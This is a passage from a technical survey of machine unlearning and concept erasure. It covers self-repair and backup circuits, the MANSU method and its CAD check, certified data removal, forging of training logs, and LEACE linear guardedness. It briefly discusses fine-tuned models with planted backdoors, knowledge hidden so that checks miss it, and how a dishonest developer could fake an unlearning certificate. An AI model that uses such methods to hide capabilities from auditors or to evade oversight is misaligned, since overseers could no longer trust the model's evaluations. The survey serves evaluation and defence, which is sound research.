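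This is self-repair, in which later components compensate for the loss of an earlier one while the model runs, without further training. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed it in a larger model recalling facts. When one attention layer was switched off, a later one compensated. The paper also showed that late MLPs normally lower the probability of whichever answer is leading.

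A made-up example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that head A adds 3 to the score of the right answer, head B adds 1, and a late MLP subtracts 1, for a total of 3. With A switched off, B adds 2.5 and the MLP subtracts only 0.5, so the total is 2. Then

compensation = direct effect − total effect = 3 − 1 = 2

Head A contributed 3 directly, but the model lost only 1 when A was switched off. Measuring A's importance by switching it off would underrate A, and measuring direct contributions while A was still on would underrate B.

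Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair across several families of models on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Some of it occurs because removing a component can shrink the residual stream, and the rescaling before the output then enlarges everything that is left. This effect doesn't require a spare copy of the knowledge, so self-repair is a reason to suspect another route to the target but not proof of one.

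Missing part of the mechanism is a particular problem for methods that freeze everything outside a chosen circuit. Training on the forget loss continues until the output changes, but the frozen backups outside the circuit keep supplying the answer. The easiest way to lower the loss may be for the edited components to counteract the backups. This suppresses the behaviour without removing it, which the method was designed to avoid. When training can change the whole model, it can also change the backups, although it may still only block them.

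A better test for backups is to remove the components already found and then search again. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests small groups of neurons for necessity (the behaviour fails without them) and sufficiency (they can support the behaviour with most other neurons removed). It then tests every subset of some groups and measures how much the model's predictions change. One group of nine neurons in seven layers handles the plural "-s". Another group of nine, spread over layers 0 to 29, controls the choice between "there is" and "there are".

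These tests are unusually thorough, but they are feasible only because the groups are small. Nine neurons have 512 subsets, while the 44 neurons behind one of the simpler facts have nearly 18 trillion. The subset tests also used only prompts on which the whole group had already passed the tests of necessity and sufficiency, 100 for each group. A guarantee would also have to cover the prompts on which the group fails, because the model may be using something else there.

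### Components shared with harmless knowledge

A complete mechanism is of little use to a developer who can't remove it without ruining the model. An easily overlooked example is the neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author. It counts as tidy by Shone and Dunlap's measure of whether a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time, because it adds only one token in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John", so a search based on such descriptions could miss it.

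If Cammarata's account is correct and neurons group similar things together, removing a neuron for virology would mostly damage other knowledge of virology. Under superposition, it might damage something arbitrary, such as knowledge of French cooking. Damage to related knowledge may be easier to predict, but developers want to remove hazardous knowledge without losing the harmless knowledge closely related to it.

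Behaviours can also share components. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models, including some with planted backdoors, with their originals and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. A neuron that helps produce a hidden behaviour may therefore still perform an ordinary function it had before. The comparison helped Shone and Dunlap find the neurons behind such behaviours, but it requires a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared.

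### MANSU and the limits of its proofs

The most ambitious attempt to base a guarantee on a circuit is MANSU (Mechanistic-Aligned Null-Space Unlearning), which Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu described in *Forgetting That Sticks* in May 2026. It mainly addresses quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. They use NF4, which rounds every weight to one of 16 levels. If unlearning changes a weight only slightly, it can round to the same level as it would have without unlearning, and some of the forgotten knowledge may return.

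Sadhu and colleagues explain the small changes with a bound. Let n be the number of weights that change, F the average sensitivity of the retain loss to those weights, and r the rise in retain loss that the developer will accept. If the change is spread evenly, each weight can move by at most

√(2r / (nF))

For all 8.03 billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B, with r = 0.02 and F ≈ 1, this comes to about 0.0000022. The smallest gap between NF4 levels is about 0.00084, or 380 times as large. The weights could move that far only if the edit were confined to about 57,000 of them.

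MANSU first ranks the 32 MLP layers by edge attribution, which estimates how much each connection affects the answer, and selects ten. It then trains only those layers to do badly on the forget set, while freezing the 1% of their weights that matter most to the retain set. Finally, if a weight has moved by less than the smallest gap, MANSU moves it by the full gap in the same direction.

The last step is rather crude, because it gives the same push to a weight that had moved by a billionth as to one that had moved halfway. The final edit also changes about 3.2% of the model's weights, some 4,500 times as many as the bound allows. By the same formula, moving that many weights that far should raise the retain loss by about 90, which didn't happen. Either the assumed sensitivity must be far too high for these weights, or the formula must fail for changes this large.

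Two formal results underlie MANSU's claim to a guarantee:

- **The theorem** gives an upper limit on how much an edit can raise the retain loss, and shows that this limit is lower for an edit confined to a circuit than for one spread over the model. It assumes directions in which the retain loss is flat, which MANSU only approximates by freezing the most sensitive weights. The limit also contains an error term that grows with the cube of the edit's overall length. With 3.2% of the weights moved by at least the smallest gap, that length is at least 13, so the limit isn't very informative.
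- **The lemma** states that a weight takes a different value after rounding if it has moved by at least the width of its own rounding interval. This is correct, but MANSU sets its minimum from the smallest gap anywhere on the scale. NF4's levels are unevenly spaced. If a weight lies at a random point in an interval three times as wide as its move, it has only about a one-in-three chance of ending up on a new level. The software also uses an approximate minimum that may be wrong by up to a factor of ten.

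The theorem concerns damage to what the model should keep, and the lemma concerns whether the changed weights stay changed after rounding. Neither result covers the knowledge that MANSU is supposed to remove. A change to the weights can survive rounding without having removed any of that knowledge.

The evidence for forgetting is therefore experimental. The following results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WMDP's biology questions. Accuracy is in per cent, and the last two columns are measures of internal change:

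| Method | Biology | Biology after rounding | MMLU | Circuit divergence | Change outside circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3 | – | 60.3 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO | 44.3 | 42.3 | 56.3 | 0.849 | 0.509 |
| SimNPO | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.5 | 1.433 | 0.870 |
| LUNAR | 62.1 | 63.8 | 57.1 | 0.041 | 0.312 |
| MANSU | 43.0 | 39.0 | 57.3 | 1.143 | 0.138 |
| MANSU, random components | 50.0 | 47.6 | 47.0 | 0.743 | 0.394 |
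| MANSU, lowest-ranked components | 55.1 | 57.9 | 45.1 | 0.511 | 0.481 |

MANSU's forgetting survives rounding, and its score falls slightly further. But 39% is well above chance. If the model can answer some of the questions and picks at random on the rest, it can still answer about 19% of them, compared with 68% before unlearning. NPO, which uses no circuit, came within about three points of MANSU on every accuracy measure in the table.

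Sadhu and colleagues also aimed to keep performance on retained material within two points of the original. But MANSU's accuracy on a retained set of biology questions fell from 76.3% to 52.3%, so the edit evidently removed much that it was meant to keep.

MANSU may also have missed part of the mechanism because it relied on edge attribution, a form of output tracing, which selected layers 14 to 17, 19 to 21 and 29 to 31. Guo and colleagues located fact lookup in layers 2 to 8 of the closely related Llama-3-8B, and found that edits chosen by output tracing left knowledge recoverable. The model may not recall biology the way it recalls athletes' sports, but if it does, MANSU leaves untouched the layers where the knowledge enters the residual stream.

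### Whether a circuit check could certify removal

Sadhu and colleagues don't rely on accuracy alone. They also propose Circuit Attribution Divergence (CAD), the "circuit divergence" in the table, to tell whether an edit has dismantled a circuit or merely bypassed it. They score each connection e in the original circuit C, run the same attribution on the unlearned model, and compare:

CAD = Σ |s_e(original) − s_e(unlearned)| / Σ |s_e(original)|

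Both sums cover the connections in C. A CAD near 0 means the circuit contributes to the answer as it did before, and they take a CAD near 1 to mean that the edit has dismantled the circuit. If three connections have scores of 4, 3 and 1 and all three scores drop to zero, CAD is 8/8 = 1.

The MANSU paper's main evidence that localisation matters is a comparison with random components. MANSU's CAD was 1.143 when it edited the circuit and 0.743 when it edited a random set of the same size. The paper presents this as a rebuttal of researchers who doubt that attribution finds useful targets for unlearning. The result does suggest that attribution picked better than chance, since the random edit also did worse on forgetting and on MMLU. But the comparison used only one random set, and the two edits didn't reach the same level of forgetting, which makes the CAD values harder to compare.

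The 0.743 is also surprisingly high for a check on whether an edit hit its target. Even the lowest-ranked components gave 0.511. Editing the wrong part of the model can evidently change the circuit's scores by half or more, so a developer could not conclude much from a CAD of 0.7.

A CAD above 1 is even odder, because it requires some connections to have reversed their effect or more than doubled it. For example, if the scores of 4, 3 and 1 become −1, −0.5 and 0, CAD is 9.5/8, or about 1.19. Sadhu and colleagues count such reversals as structural change too, and they are right that the weights have changed. But if the edit were suppressing the right answer, one would expect some connections to push against it like this.

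A more basic problem with CAD as a test of completeness is that it leaves out connections outside the original circuit. If the three connections fall to zero and a backup elsewhere goes from 0 to 8, CAD is still exactly 1, even though the model still gives the answer.

The check could also give a false pass if something near the model's output blocks the answer. An attribution score depends on how strongly the final answer responds to a connection. A block near the output can reduce that response to zero for every earlier connection, which raises CAD to 1 even though the knowledge is still in place. Sadhu and colleagues expect CAD to stay near 0 when a method only redirects the output, and it did for LUNAR, which edits a single part outside the circuit. But the LUNAR model still answered 62.1% of the biology questions correctly, so its knowledge was not well hidden.

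General damage raises CAD too. SimNPO had a higher CAD than MANSU, but its MMLU score had fallen to 29.5%, close to guessing. Sadhu and colleagues accept that CAD alone doesn't certify removal, and ask for a high CAD and little change outside the circuit. The second condition rules out SimNPO, but it doesn't detect a backup that was already working or one that needs only a small change to take over.

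The paper's own results for Qwen-3-8B show that the combined check can't certify removal. MANSU's CAD was 1.089 and the change outside the circuit was fairly small, at 0.224, which under the proposed reading means the edit had dismantled the circuit. But the model still got 61.7% of the biology questions right, down from 80.3%.

A stronger check would rerun attribution over the whole unlearned model and compare the result with that of a reference model that never learned the target. It would also have to flag a model in which researchers had hidden the knowledge, as Deeb and Roger did with birthdays. It would still cover only the prompts in the test, and the scores would still be gradient-based estimates. CAD is more useful for rejecting claims of removal. If a model has stopped giving an answer but its original circuit still scores as before, a developer has good reason to look for whatever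 is blocking the answer.

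## Certified removal of training data

The strongest formal guarantees in machine unlearning are based on comparing two ways of producing a model. One is to train on all the data and then unlearn the forget set, and the other is to train without the forget set. If both produce the same models equally often, nobody needs to find a mechanism or know which weights the data affected.

### Exact removal

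Suppose that a model is just the average of four numbers, 2, 4, 6 and 12, so its only weight is 6. If the developer has kept the sum (24) and the count (4), removing the 12 takes one subtraction:

(24 − 12) / 3 = 4

The new model's value, 4, is exactly the average of 2, 4 and 6, so nobody can learn anything about the 12 from the new model alone. Cao and Yang's method for simple systems works the same way. But anyone who also saw the old model can work out the deleted number, since 4 × 6 − 3 × 4 = 12. The guarantee covers only the new model, and a developer who has already published the old weights can't take them back.

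When a neural network is trained, its starting weights and the order of the examples are random. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines removal as exact if training on a record and then unlearning it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without the record. Retraining from scratch without the record meets this standard by definition.

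SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) reduces the computation needed to retrain after a record is deleted. The developer splits the data into shards and trains one model on each. The models then vote on every answer. Each record affects only the model for its shard, so deleting a record means retraining only that model. The developer also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves a copy of the model before adding each slice. Retraining can then start from the last copy saved before the deleted record was added.

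With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletion requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of purchases. For 18 requests on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. The speedup is far below 20-fold because the requests fall in different shards. Eight records spread at random affect almost seven of the 20 shards on average.

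SISA did much worse on ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task. It was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and the share of images with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which matters more when the task is hard. Starting from a pretrained model reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but SISA then can't remove anything the model learned in pretraining. Bogen and colleagues also point out that developers can't apply such methods to an existing model like Llama 3 405B, because training has to follow the required structure from the start.

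### What certified unlearning promises

Certified unlearning allows a small difference between the two ways of producing a model. For any set T of possible models, let P_unlearned(T) be the probability that training on everything and then unlearning gives a model in T. Let P_retrained(T) be the probability that retraining without the forget set does so. The method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every T,

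P_unlearned(T) ≤ e^ε · P_retrained(T) + δ

P_retrained(T) ≤ e^ε · P_unlearned(T) + δ

Here ε limits the ratio between two probabilities, whereas in the earlier definition of removal ε was a difference between two scores. The number δ allows a small probability that the limit on the ratio fails.

For example, let T be the set of models that can complete a sentence with Marta's phone number. If ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and 1% of retrained models can do this, then at most about 1.1% of unlearned models can.

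Because the definition covers every set of models, it also covers every attack on the weights. Suppose that an adversary trains the model for another month and then asks for the number. The attack works on some weights and fails on others, so the inequality applies to the weights on which it works. For any recovery procedure with a score s between 0 and 1,

average s from unlearned weights ≤ e^ε · (average s from retrained weights) + δ

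If an attack on retrained models scores 25% on average, the same attack on models certified at ε = 0.1 can average at most about 27.6%. This bound holds however much computing power the adversary has, so it is a far stronger guarantee than any recovery test can provide.

Unlearned weights can be very close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a record was in the training data. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. In it, a model has one weight for each person, which stays at exactly zero unless that person's record was in the training data. If unlearning reduces the weight to 0.001, anybody who looks at it can tell that the record was there. The developer needs to add noise to hide the remainder.

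### The proof for simple models

Guo and colleagues prove their guarantee for linear models with a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl. If ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on record i, training minimises

L(w) = Σ ℓᵢ(w) + (λn/2) · ‖w‖²

where w stands for the weights and n for the number of records. The second term penalises large weights and ensures that the loss has a single lowest point, w*.

At w*, the gradient of the total loss is zero. The last record's share of this gradient is

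Δ = ∇ℓₙ(w*) + λw*

Without that record, the gradient at w* is therefore −Δ, and the lowest point is somewhere else. To find it, let H be the Hessian of the remaining loss, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After a small move v, the gradient is about −Δ + Hv. Setting this to zero gives v = H⁻¹Δ, so the new weights are

w_new = w* + H⁻¹Δ

This is called a Newton step. For example, if w is fitted to the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12, with a loss of ½(w − x)² on each number x and no penalty, then w* is their average, 6. Removing 12 gives Δ = 6 − 12 = −6 and H = 3, so w_new = 6 − 2 = 4, which is the average of the remaining numbers. The step is exact here because the curvature of a squared loss is the same everywhere.

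With other losses, such as the one used in logistic regression, the curvature changes along the way and the step misses slightly. The gradient left over at w_new, called the residual, measures the error. To bound it, Guo and colleagues assume that each record's input has length at most 1, that the gradient of its loss is at most C, and that the curvature changes at a rate of at most γ. Then Δ is at most 2C, and H is at least λ(n − 1) in every direction because of the penalty. The step is therefore no longer than 2C / (λ(n − 1)). The residual is at most γ(n − 1) times the square of the step:

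residual ≤ 4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

For logistic regression, C = 1 and γ = 1/4, so with a million records and λ = 0.01, the residual is at most about 0.01.

To mask the residual, the developer adds a random term b · w to the loss during the original training. If the Newton step leaves a residual u, then w_new is exactly the lowest point that retraining would have found with b − u in place of b. So an observer can't tell whether the developer used the record, drew b and then unlearned, or never used the record and drew b − u. The two are almost equally likely if the noise is large compared with u. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the condition is

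σ ≥ √(2 ln(1.5/δ)) · (bound on the residual) / ε

With δ = 0.0001, the square root is about 4.4. A model trained with σ = 10 and certified at ε = 1 can therefore accumulate a total residual of about 2.28, or 228 deletions if each adds 0.01, before the developer has to retrain.

On real data, the worst-case bound was several orders of magnitude too high, so Guo and colleagues compute a tighter one from the actual records at each deletion. Removing an unusual record uses up more of the allowance. In a model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, the oddly shaped digits had the greatest influence on the weights and were the hardest to remove.

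The largest test in "Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models" used about a million photographs from LSUN, a dataset of scenes. Supporting more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 reduced the model's accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. The certificate covered only a linear classifier on top of a much larger network, which other researchers had trained on a billion Instagram images, so it gave no guarantee to people whose pictures were among those images.

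The alternative is to train the lower network with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record by adding noise throughout training. A differentially private model needs no unlearning step because it hardly depends on any one record, but it can be much less accurate. On SVHN, a small private network with two convolutional layers reached only 22.7% accuracy at ε ≈ 0.1. When Guo and colleagues used a private network only to process the images and put a classifier with certified removal on top, accuracy rose to 71.2%, though that model was designed for only ten deletions.

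Later work has improved the method for simple models. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that a second Newton step makes the error much smaller when a model has about as many weights as training records. With p weights, the error is proportional to p^−0.5 after one step and p^−1.5 after two. Another method, Descent-to-Delete, avoids the Hessian by running gradient descent on the retained data and then adding noise. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) explains that each descent step multiplies the distance to the new lowest point of the loss by (L − m)/(L + m), where L and m are bounds on the largest and smallest curvature. If L is three times m, ten steps cut the distance to about a thousandth.

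### Why deep networks are harder

Almost every assumption in this proof fails for a deep network. The loss has many minima, so retraining without a record could end at a different one, which a Newton step from the old weights would not reach. Training usually stops before it reaches any minimum. The Hessian may not be invertible, and for a model with eight billion weights it would have about 64 billion billion entries.

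*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes adding a multiple of the identity matrix to a Hessian that would otherwise make the step unstable. A proof still needs facts about the loss that are hard to check. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, note that earlier certified methods for non-convex losses all require a smooth loss, which excludes many common networks. Some also require the developer to know how smooth the loss is, or assume that it has a single lowest point.

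Koloskova and colleagues need no assumptions about the loss. Their main method is noisy fine-tuning on the retained data:

1. Scale the weights down if their overall length is more than C₀.
2. Compute a gradient on retained data, limit its length to C₁, and take a step with learning rate γ.
3. Add random noise to every weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been T rounds.

To see why this works, compare a run that starts from the original model with one that starts from a retrained model. The first step leaves the two at most 2C₀ apart. Each later step can push them at most 2γC₁ further apart, whatever the loss looks like, while the noise makes it harder to tell which run is which. The simplest form of the guarantee requires noise with variance

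σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + γC₁T)² / (ε²T)

in each round. The size of the forget set doesn't appear in the formula, so the same noise covers one record or a million.

However, the noise has to be very large. Using more rounds reduces the noise added in each one, but the total variance for each weight is always at least 9 ln(1/δ) · C₀²/ε². With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, each weight receives noise with a standard deviation of about 10C₀, where C₀ is the length of the entire weight vector. In a network with a million weights, the accumulated noise vector would be roughly 10,000 times as long as the weight vector. Fine-tuning has to repair the damage while the noise is being added.

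This calculation is only a rough guide, because Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter formula in practice and also have a version with weight decay, which shrinks old noise. They report better results than existing baselines. But the ratio grows with the square root of the number of weights, which is a serious obstacle for language models. A follow-up, *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026), aims to reduce the loss of accuracy.

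Both papers compare the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure, rather than with an ordinary retrained model. This is a legitimate standard for removal, but it doesn't measure whether the model still works. A developer could replace every weight with a random number and satisfy the definition with ε and δ both zero. A certificate is therefore of little use without the accuracy of the model it applies to.

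Other recent proofs still concern much simpler models. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) uses logistic or exponential regression with a linear model as its working example, and *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) leaves non-convex losses to future work. According to *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025), its proof should extend to some non-convex losses if the lowest point of the loss stays in the same valley after the deletion, but this condition is hard to establish for a real network. Bogen and colleagues write that nearly all methods of this kind were designed for tasks such as classification and are very expensive at the scale of generative AI.

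### Why the forget set is not enough

All the certified methods above use the retained data. Gradient ascent and NPO can run on the forget set alone, so they need much less compute for a large language model. But Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that such methods can't reliably match retraining when a model is trained in stages.

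The reason is that the order of the stages affects the weights, and gradient ascent magnifies the difference. Take a model with one weight θ and a forget set that contains a single target value y, with loss (θ − y)². A step of gradient ascent is

θ ← θ + 2η(θ − y)

If two models saw the same data in different orders, their weights might differ by 0.01. Each step multiplies the difference by 1 + 2η. With η = 0.05, the difference after 50 steps is 117 times as large, or about 1.2. If both models are supposed to match the same retrained model, at least one does not. Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression, in which the gap between the two models' predictions grows exponentially with the number of steps.

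They had no such proof for language models, so they ran an experiment, fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights on four datasets, one after another. The forget set was a collection of safety refusals. They changed only its place in the sequence and kept the other three datasets in the same order, so all versions of a model had the same retraining target.

The versions behaved very differently after the same unlearning procedure. With NPO on the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 2.2 when the forget set had come first or second, 3.4 when it had come third, and 0.7 when it had come last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the forget set had come last. The models' loss of accuracy on mathematics problems varied by more than 20 percentage points.

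The result applies only to methods that use gradients on the forget set and nothing else. Many developers add a retain loss, which takes a method outside the theorem but doesn't give it a certificate. Yu and colleagues also exclude certified methods, which avoid the problem by using the retained data as well. The Newton step uses the curvature of the loss on that data, and noisy fine-tuning trains on it in every round.

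### From records to behaviours

Even a perfect certificate covers only the records in the forget set, and for a subject like virology those records are a sample of the relevant data. If a developer lists 1,000 papers and misses 5,000 others, the unlearned model can exactly match one retrained without the listed papers and still be as dangerous as before.

Large forget sets cause a further problem if the guarantee applies to one record at a time, as it does with differential privacy. Suppose that removing any single record changes the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. Removing 1,000 records one after another can change it by a factor of

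(e^0.1)^1,000 = e^100 ≈ 2.7 × 10^43

A probability can't exceed 1, so this limit has no effect unless the retrained model would show the behaviour less than once in 10^43 tries. The guarantee still holds for each record but is useless for the subject as a whole.

Methods that certify the whole forget set at once avoid this weakness. The method of Koloskova and colleagues can guarantee ε = 0.1 for all 1,000 records together. The guarantee of Guo and colleagues also covers all deletions so far, but bulk deletions quickly use up the residual it allows. The worst-case residual grows with the square of the batch size, so it is about a million times as large for 1,000 records as for one.

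Listing every relevant record may still not be enough, because a retrained model may infer the target, as with Marta's country. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a developer removes a person's records and retrains from scratch. The training data still covers similar people, so a user who supplies the person's address and demographic details may get the model to reveal something true about that person's health. They also give a real example, the image generator CommonCanvas, which was trained without unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. Its training data included people's personal photographs that contained the character, and it could still generate pictures of him.

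The certificate can still be true when the behaviour remains, because it guarantees only that the unlearned model is like the retrained one, which may have the behaviour too. To use certified unlearning against a dangerous capability, a developer would also have to show that a model trained without the forget set lacks the capability. That is an experimental question about the data, much like the one developers face when they filter data before training.

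### Checking that the developer did it

A certificate describes a procedure, but no one can tell from the finished weights alone whether the developer followed it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that different batches of records can produce almost the same training step in a neural network, because each step depends on the batch's average gradient. Similarly, 2, 4 and 6 have the same average as 1, 4 and 7. If a developer can find another batch with almost the same average gradient, it can claim to have used that batch instead.

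A dishonest developer could keep the original model and replace every batch in its training log that contained the deleted record with one that produces nearly the same update. The log would then show the same weights arising from data that never included the record, and the developer could claim to have unlearned it without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. It gets easier with larger batches, because their averages vary less. On a small image network with batches of 1,000, they found replacements that reproduced a training step with an error of about one part in a million, measured as the distance between the weights.

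They conclude that unlearning can be defined only by the procedure used, and that even with certified methods, someone must verify that the developer ran the certified algorithm. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) disputes how easy forging is. Repeating an honest training run gives slightly different results, because computers round numbers and add them in varying orders. Suliman and colleagues measured these differences and found that the errors from existing forging attacks were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who tolerates only ordinary rounding errors would therefore catch such forgeries.

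This makes training logs more credible, at least against known attacks. Someone who has only the weights can run recovery tests on the model but still can't check its certificate. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes checking the procedure with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. It also includes defences against two kinds of forging. Such a proof could show that a developer removed the listed records, but not that the list included enough records to remove a capability.

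## Proofs that a feature or behaviour is absent

Some proofs are meant to show that the finished model's internal states no longer carry a piece of information, or that the model never gives a certain kind of output, whatever the input. A certificate that records were deleted doesn't show that a behaviour is gone.

Proofs about internal states come from research on concept erasure, which grew largely out of concerns about fairness. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that screens CVs automatically and doesn't want an applicant's gender to affect the result. The developer changes the vector that a model computes for each CV so that nobody can tell the gender from it. The same idea could strengthen a claim about unlearning, because a proof could cover every linear probe. Li and colleagues trained only some linear probes on CUT's activations,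 and found that they did little better than chance.

### Guarding against linear readers

A linear reader multiplies each coordinate of a vector x by a fixed number, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w · x + b

The vectors linearly guard a concept if no linear reader can predict it with a lower average loss than a constant guess, which ignores x. This must hold for every convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression.

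Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this condition holds exactly when every class has the same mean vector. Equal means are enough because a reader's average score for a class depends only on the class mean, so every class gets the same average score. With a convex loss, varying the scores around that average can't reduce the average loss, so a reader that always gave the average score would do at least as well.

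LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. If μ is the overall mean, the formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

It works in three steps:

1. Subtract the mean and apply W, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction.
2. Apply P, which keeps only the directions that are correlated with the concept.
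3. Apply W⁺ to undo the rescaling, and subtract the result from x.

For example, suppose biographies of women have an average vector of (3, 1) and biographies of men have an average of (1, 1), with equal numbers of each. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated, LEACE sets the first one to 2 in every vector, so (5, 0) becomes (2, 0). If they are correlated, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best linear estimate from the second, which preserves more of the original vector.

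Belrose and colleagues tested this on biographies processed by BERT, an older language model. After erasure, logistic regression could predict gender only at chance level, while accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession correctly also fell, from 0.198 to 0.084. But after they refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

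### Four points that break the guarantee

Suppose class A consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with all four points equally common. Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so the points linearly guard the class, and LEACE leaves them unchanged. But the product of the coordinates is 1 for every point in A and −1 for every point in B, so multiplying them identifies the class every time.

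A linear reader that follows the rule "choose A if the coordinates add up to more than 1" classifies three of these four points correctly, while a constant guess gets two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only convex losses, because the share of wrong answers is not a convex loss.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, a common measure of how well a score ranks one class above another. If the scores in class A are 3, −1, −1 and −1 and every score in class B is 0, both classes average 0. But a random member of B outranks a random member of A three times out of four. A developer who claims linear guardedness therefore has to say how the adversary measures success.

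The guarantee can also fail when a linear classifier has more than two possible answers. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, show this with clusters arranged like the four points. They give a classifier one weight vector for each quadrant:

(1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1)

If we multiply these vectors by 5, the scores for the point (1, 1) are 10, 0, −10 and 0. Softmax then gives the correct quadrant a probability above 99.9%, and the quadrant determines the class.

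Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a binary classifier can't leak a binary concept in this way. The proof doesn't cover a language model's output layer, which is a linear classifier with tens of thousands of classes. Some researchers had argued that this layer could not recover an erased concept because it is linear. A leak of this kind may also explain why refitting the profession classifier brought back some of the gap between men and women.

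### Erasing a concept from every layer

The layers of a transformer aren't linear readers either. An MLP needs only two neurons to separate the four points:

max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

The sum is 2 for both points in class A and 0 for both in class B. If the MLP writes this sum to the residual stream, a linear reader at the next layer can recover the concept that LEACE was supposed to erase.

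Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer, a method they call concept scrubbing. Erasing a concept at one layer changes the inputs to later layers, so they work through the model in order. They fit LEACE to the first layer's activations, erase the concept, run the result through the next layer, and repeat.

They used this to erase parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from LLaMA and Pythia, two families of language models. The table gives the loss on ordinary text in bits per byte, where lower is better:

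| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Parts of speech erased | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| Guessing from token frequencies | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues take the large increase as strong evidence that language models rely on parts of speech, since erasing random directions did almost no damage. But after scrubbing, the largest Pythia model predicted tokens less well than a guess based only on how common each token is. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use token frequencies, so the scrubbing probably damaged other things too. Parts of speech are also an unusually broad target, and Belrose and colleagues want to see tests on much narrower concepts.

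*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used concept scrubbing to erase syntactic features from transformers trained for translation and semantic parsing. Afterwards, in almost every setting, a linear probe labelled every word correctly in 0% of the test sentences. The paper concludes that any features encoded nonlinearly should be negligible. The probe is poor evidence for this, because concept scrubbing uses LEACE, which is designed to defeat linear probes. The scoring is also so strict that a probe that labels 70% of words correctly would get fewer than one in 1,000 20-word sentences entirely right. The models' performance on their tasks after all syntactic information was erased is better evidence. The paper takes it to mean that the models stored most of the syntax they used in linear form.

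Erasing a concept also does not remove the knowledge associated with it. A developer could use LEACE to stop linear classifiers from detecting whether a text is about virology, but the facts about viruses would still be in the weights. An adversary who has the weights can also leave out the erasure, as with edits to sparse autoencoder features. The proof also relies on class means computed from a sample of text, so it does not apply to other text, where the means may differ.

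### Nonlinear erasure

A stronger guarantee would cover every possible reader. If c is the concept and z the edited vector, the condition is

I(z; c) = 0

where I is mutual information, as in Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. This means that z is statistically independent of the concept, so no calculation on z, however complicated, can reveal anything about it.

This is trivially easy to achieve by replacing every vector with zeros, so the difficulty lies in keeping the rest of the information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives an upper limit on how much an edited vector can retain:

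I(z; x) ≤ H(x | c)

H(x | c) is the uncertainty about x that remains once the concept is known. For the four points, x carries two bits and the class accounts for one, so one bit is left. Deleting the second coordinate keeps that bit and removes all information about the class, because the first coordinate is equally likely to be 1 or −1 in either class. Each bit kept beyond H(x | c) leaks at least one bit about the concept.

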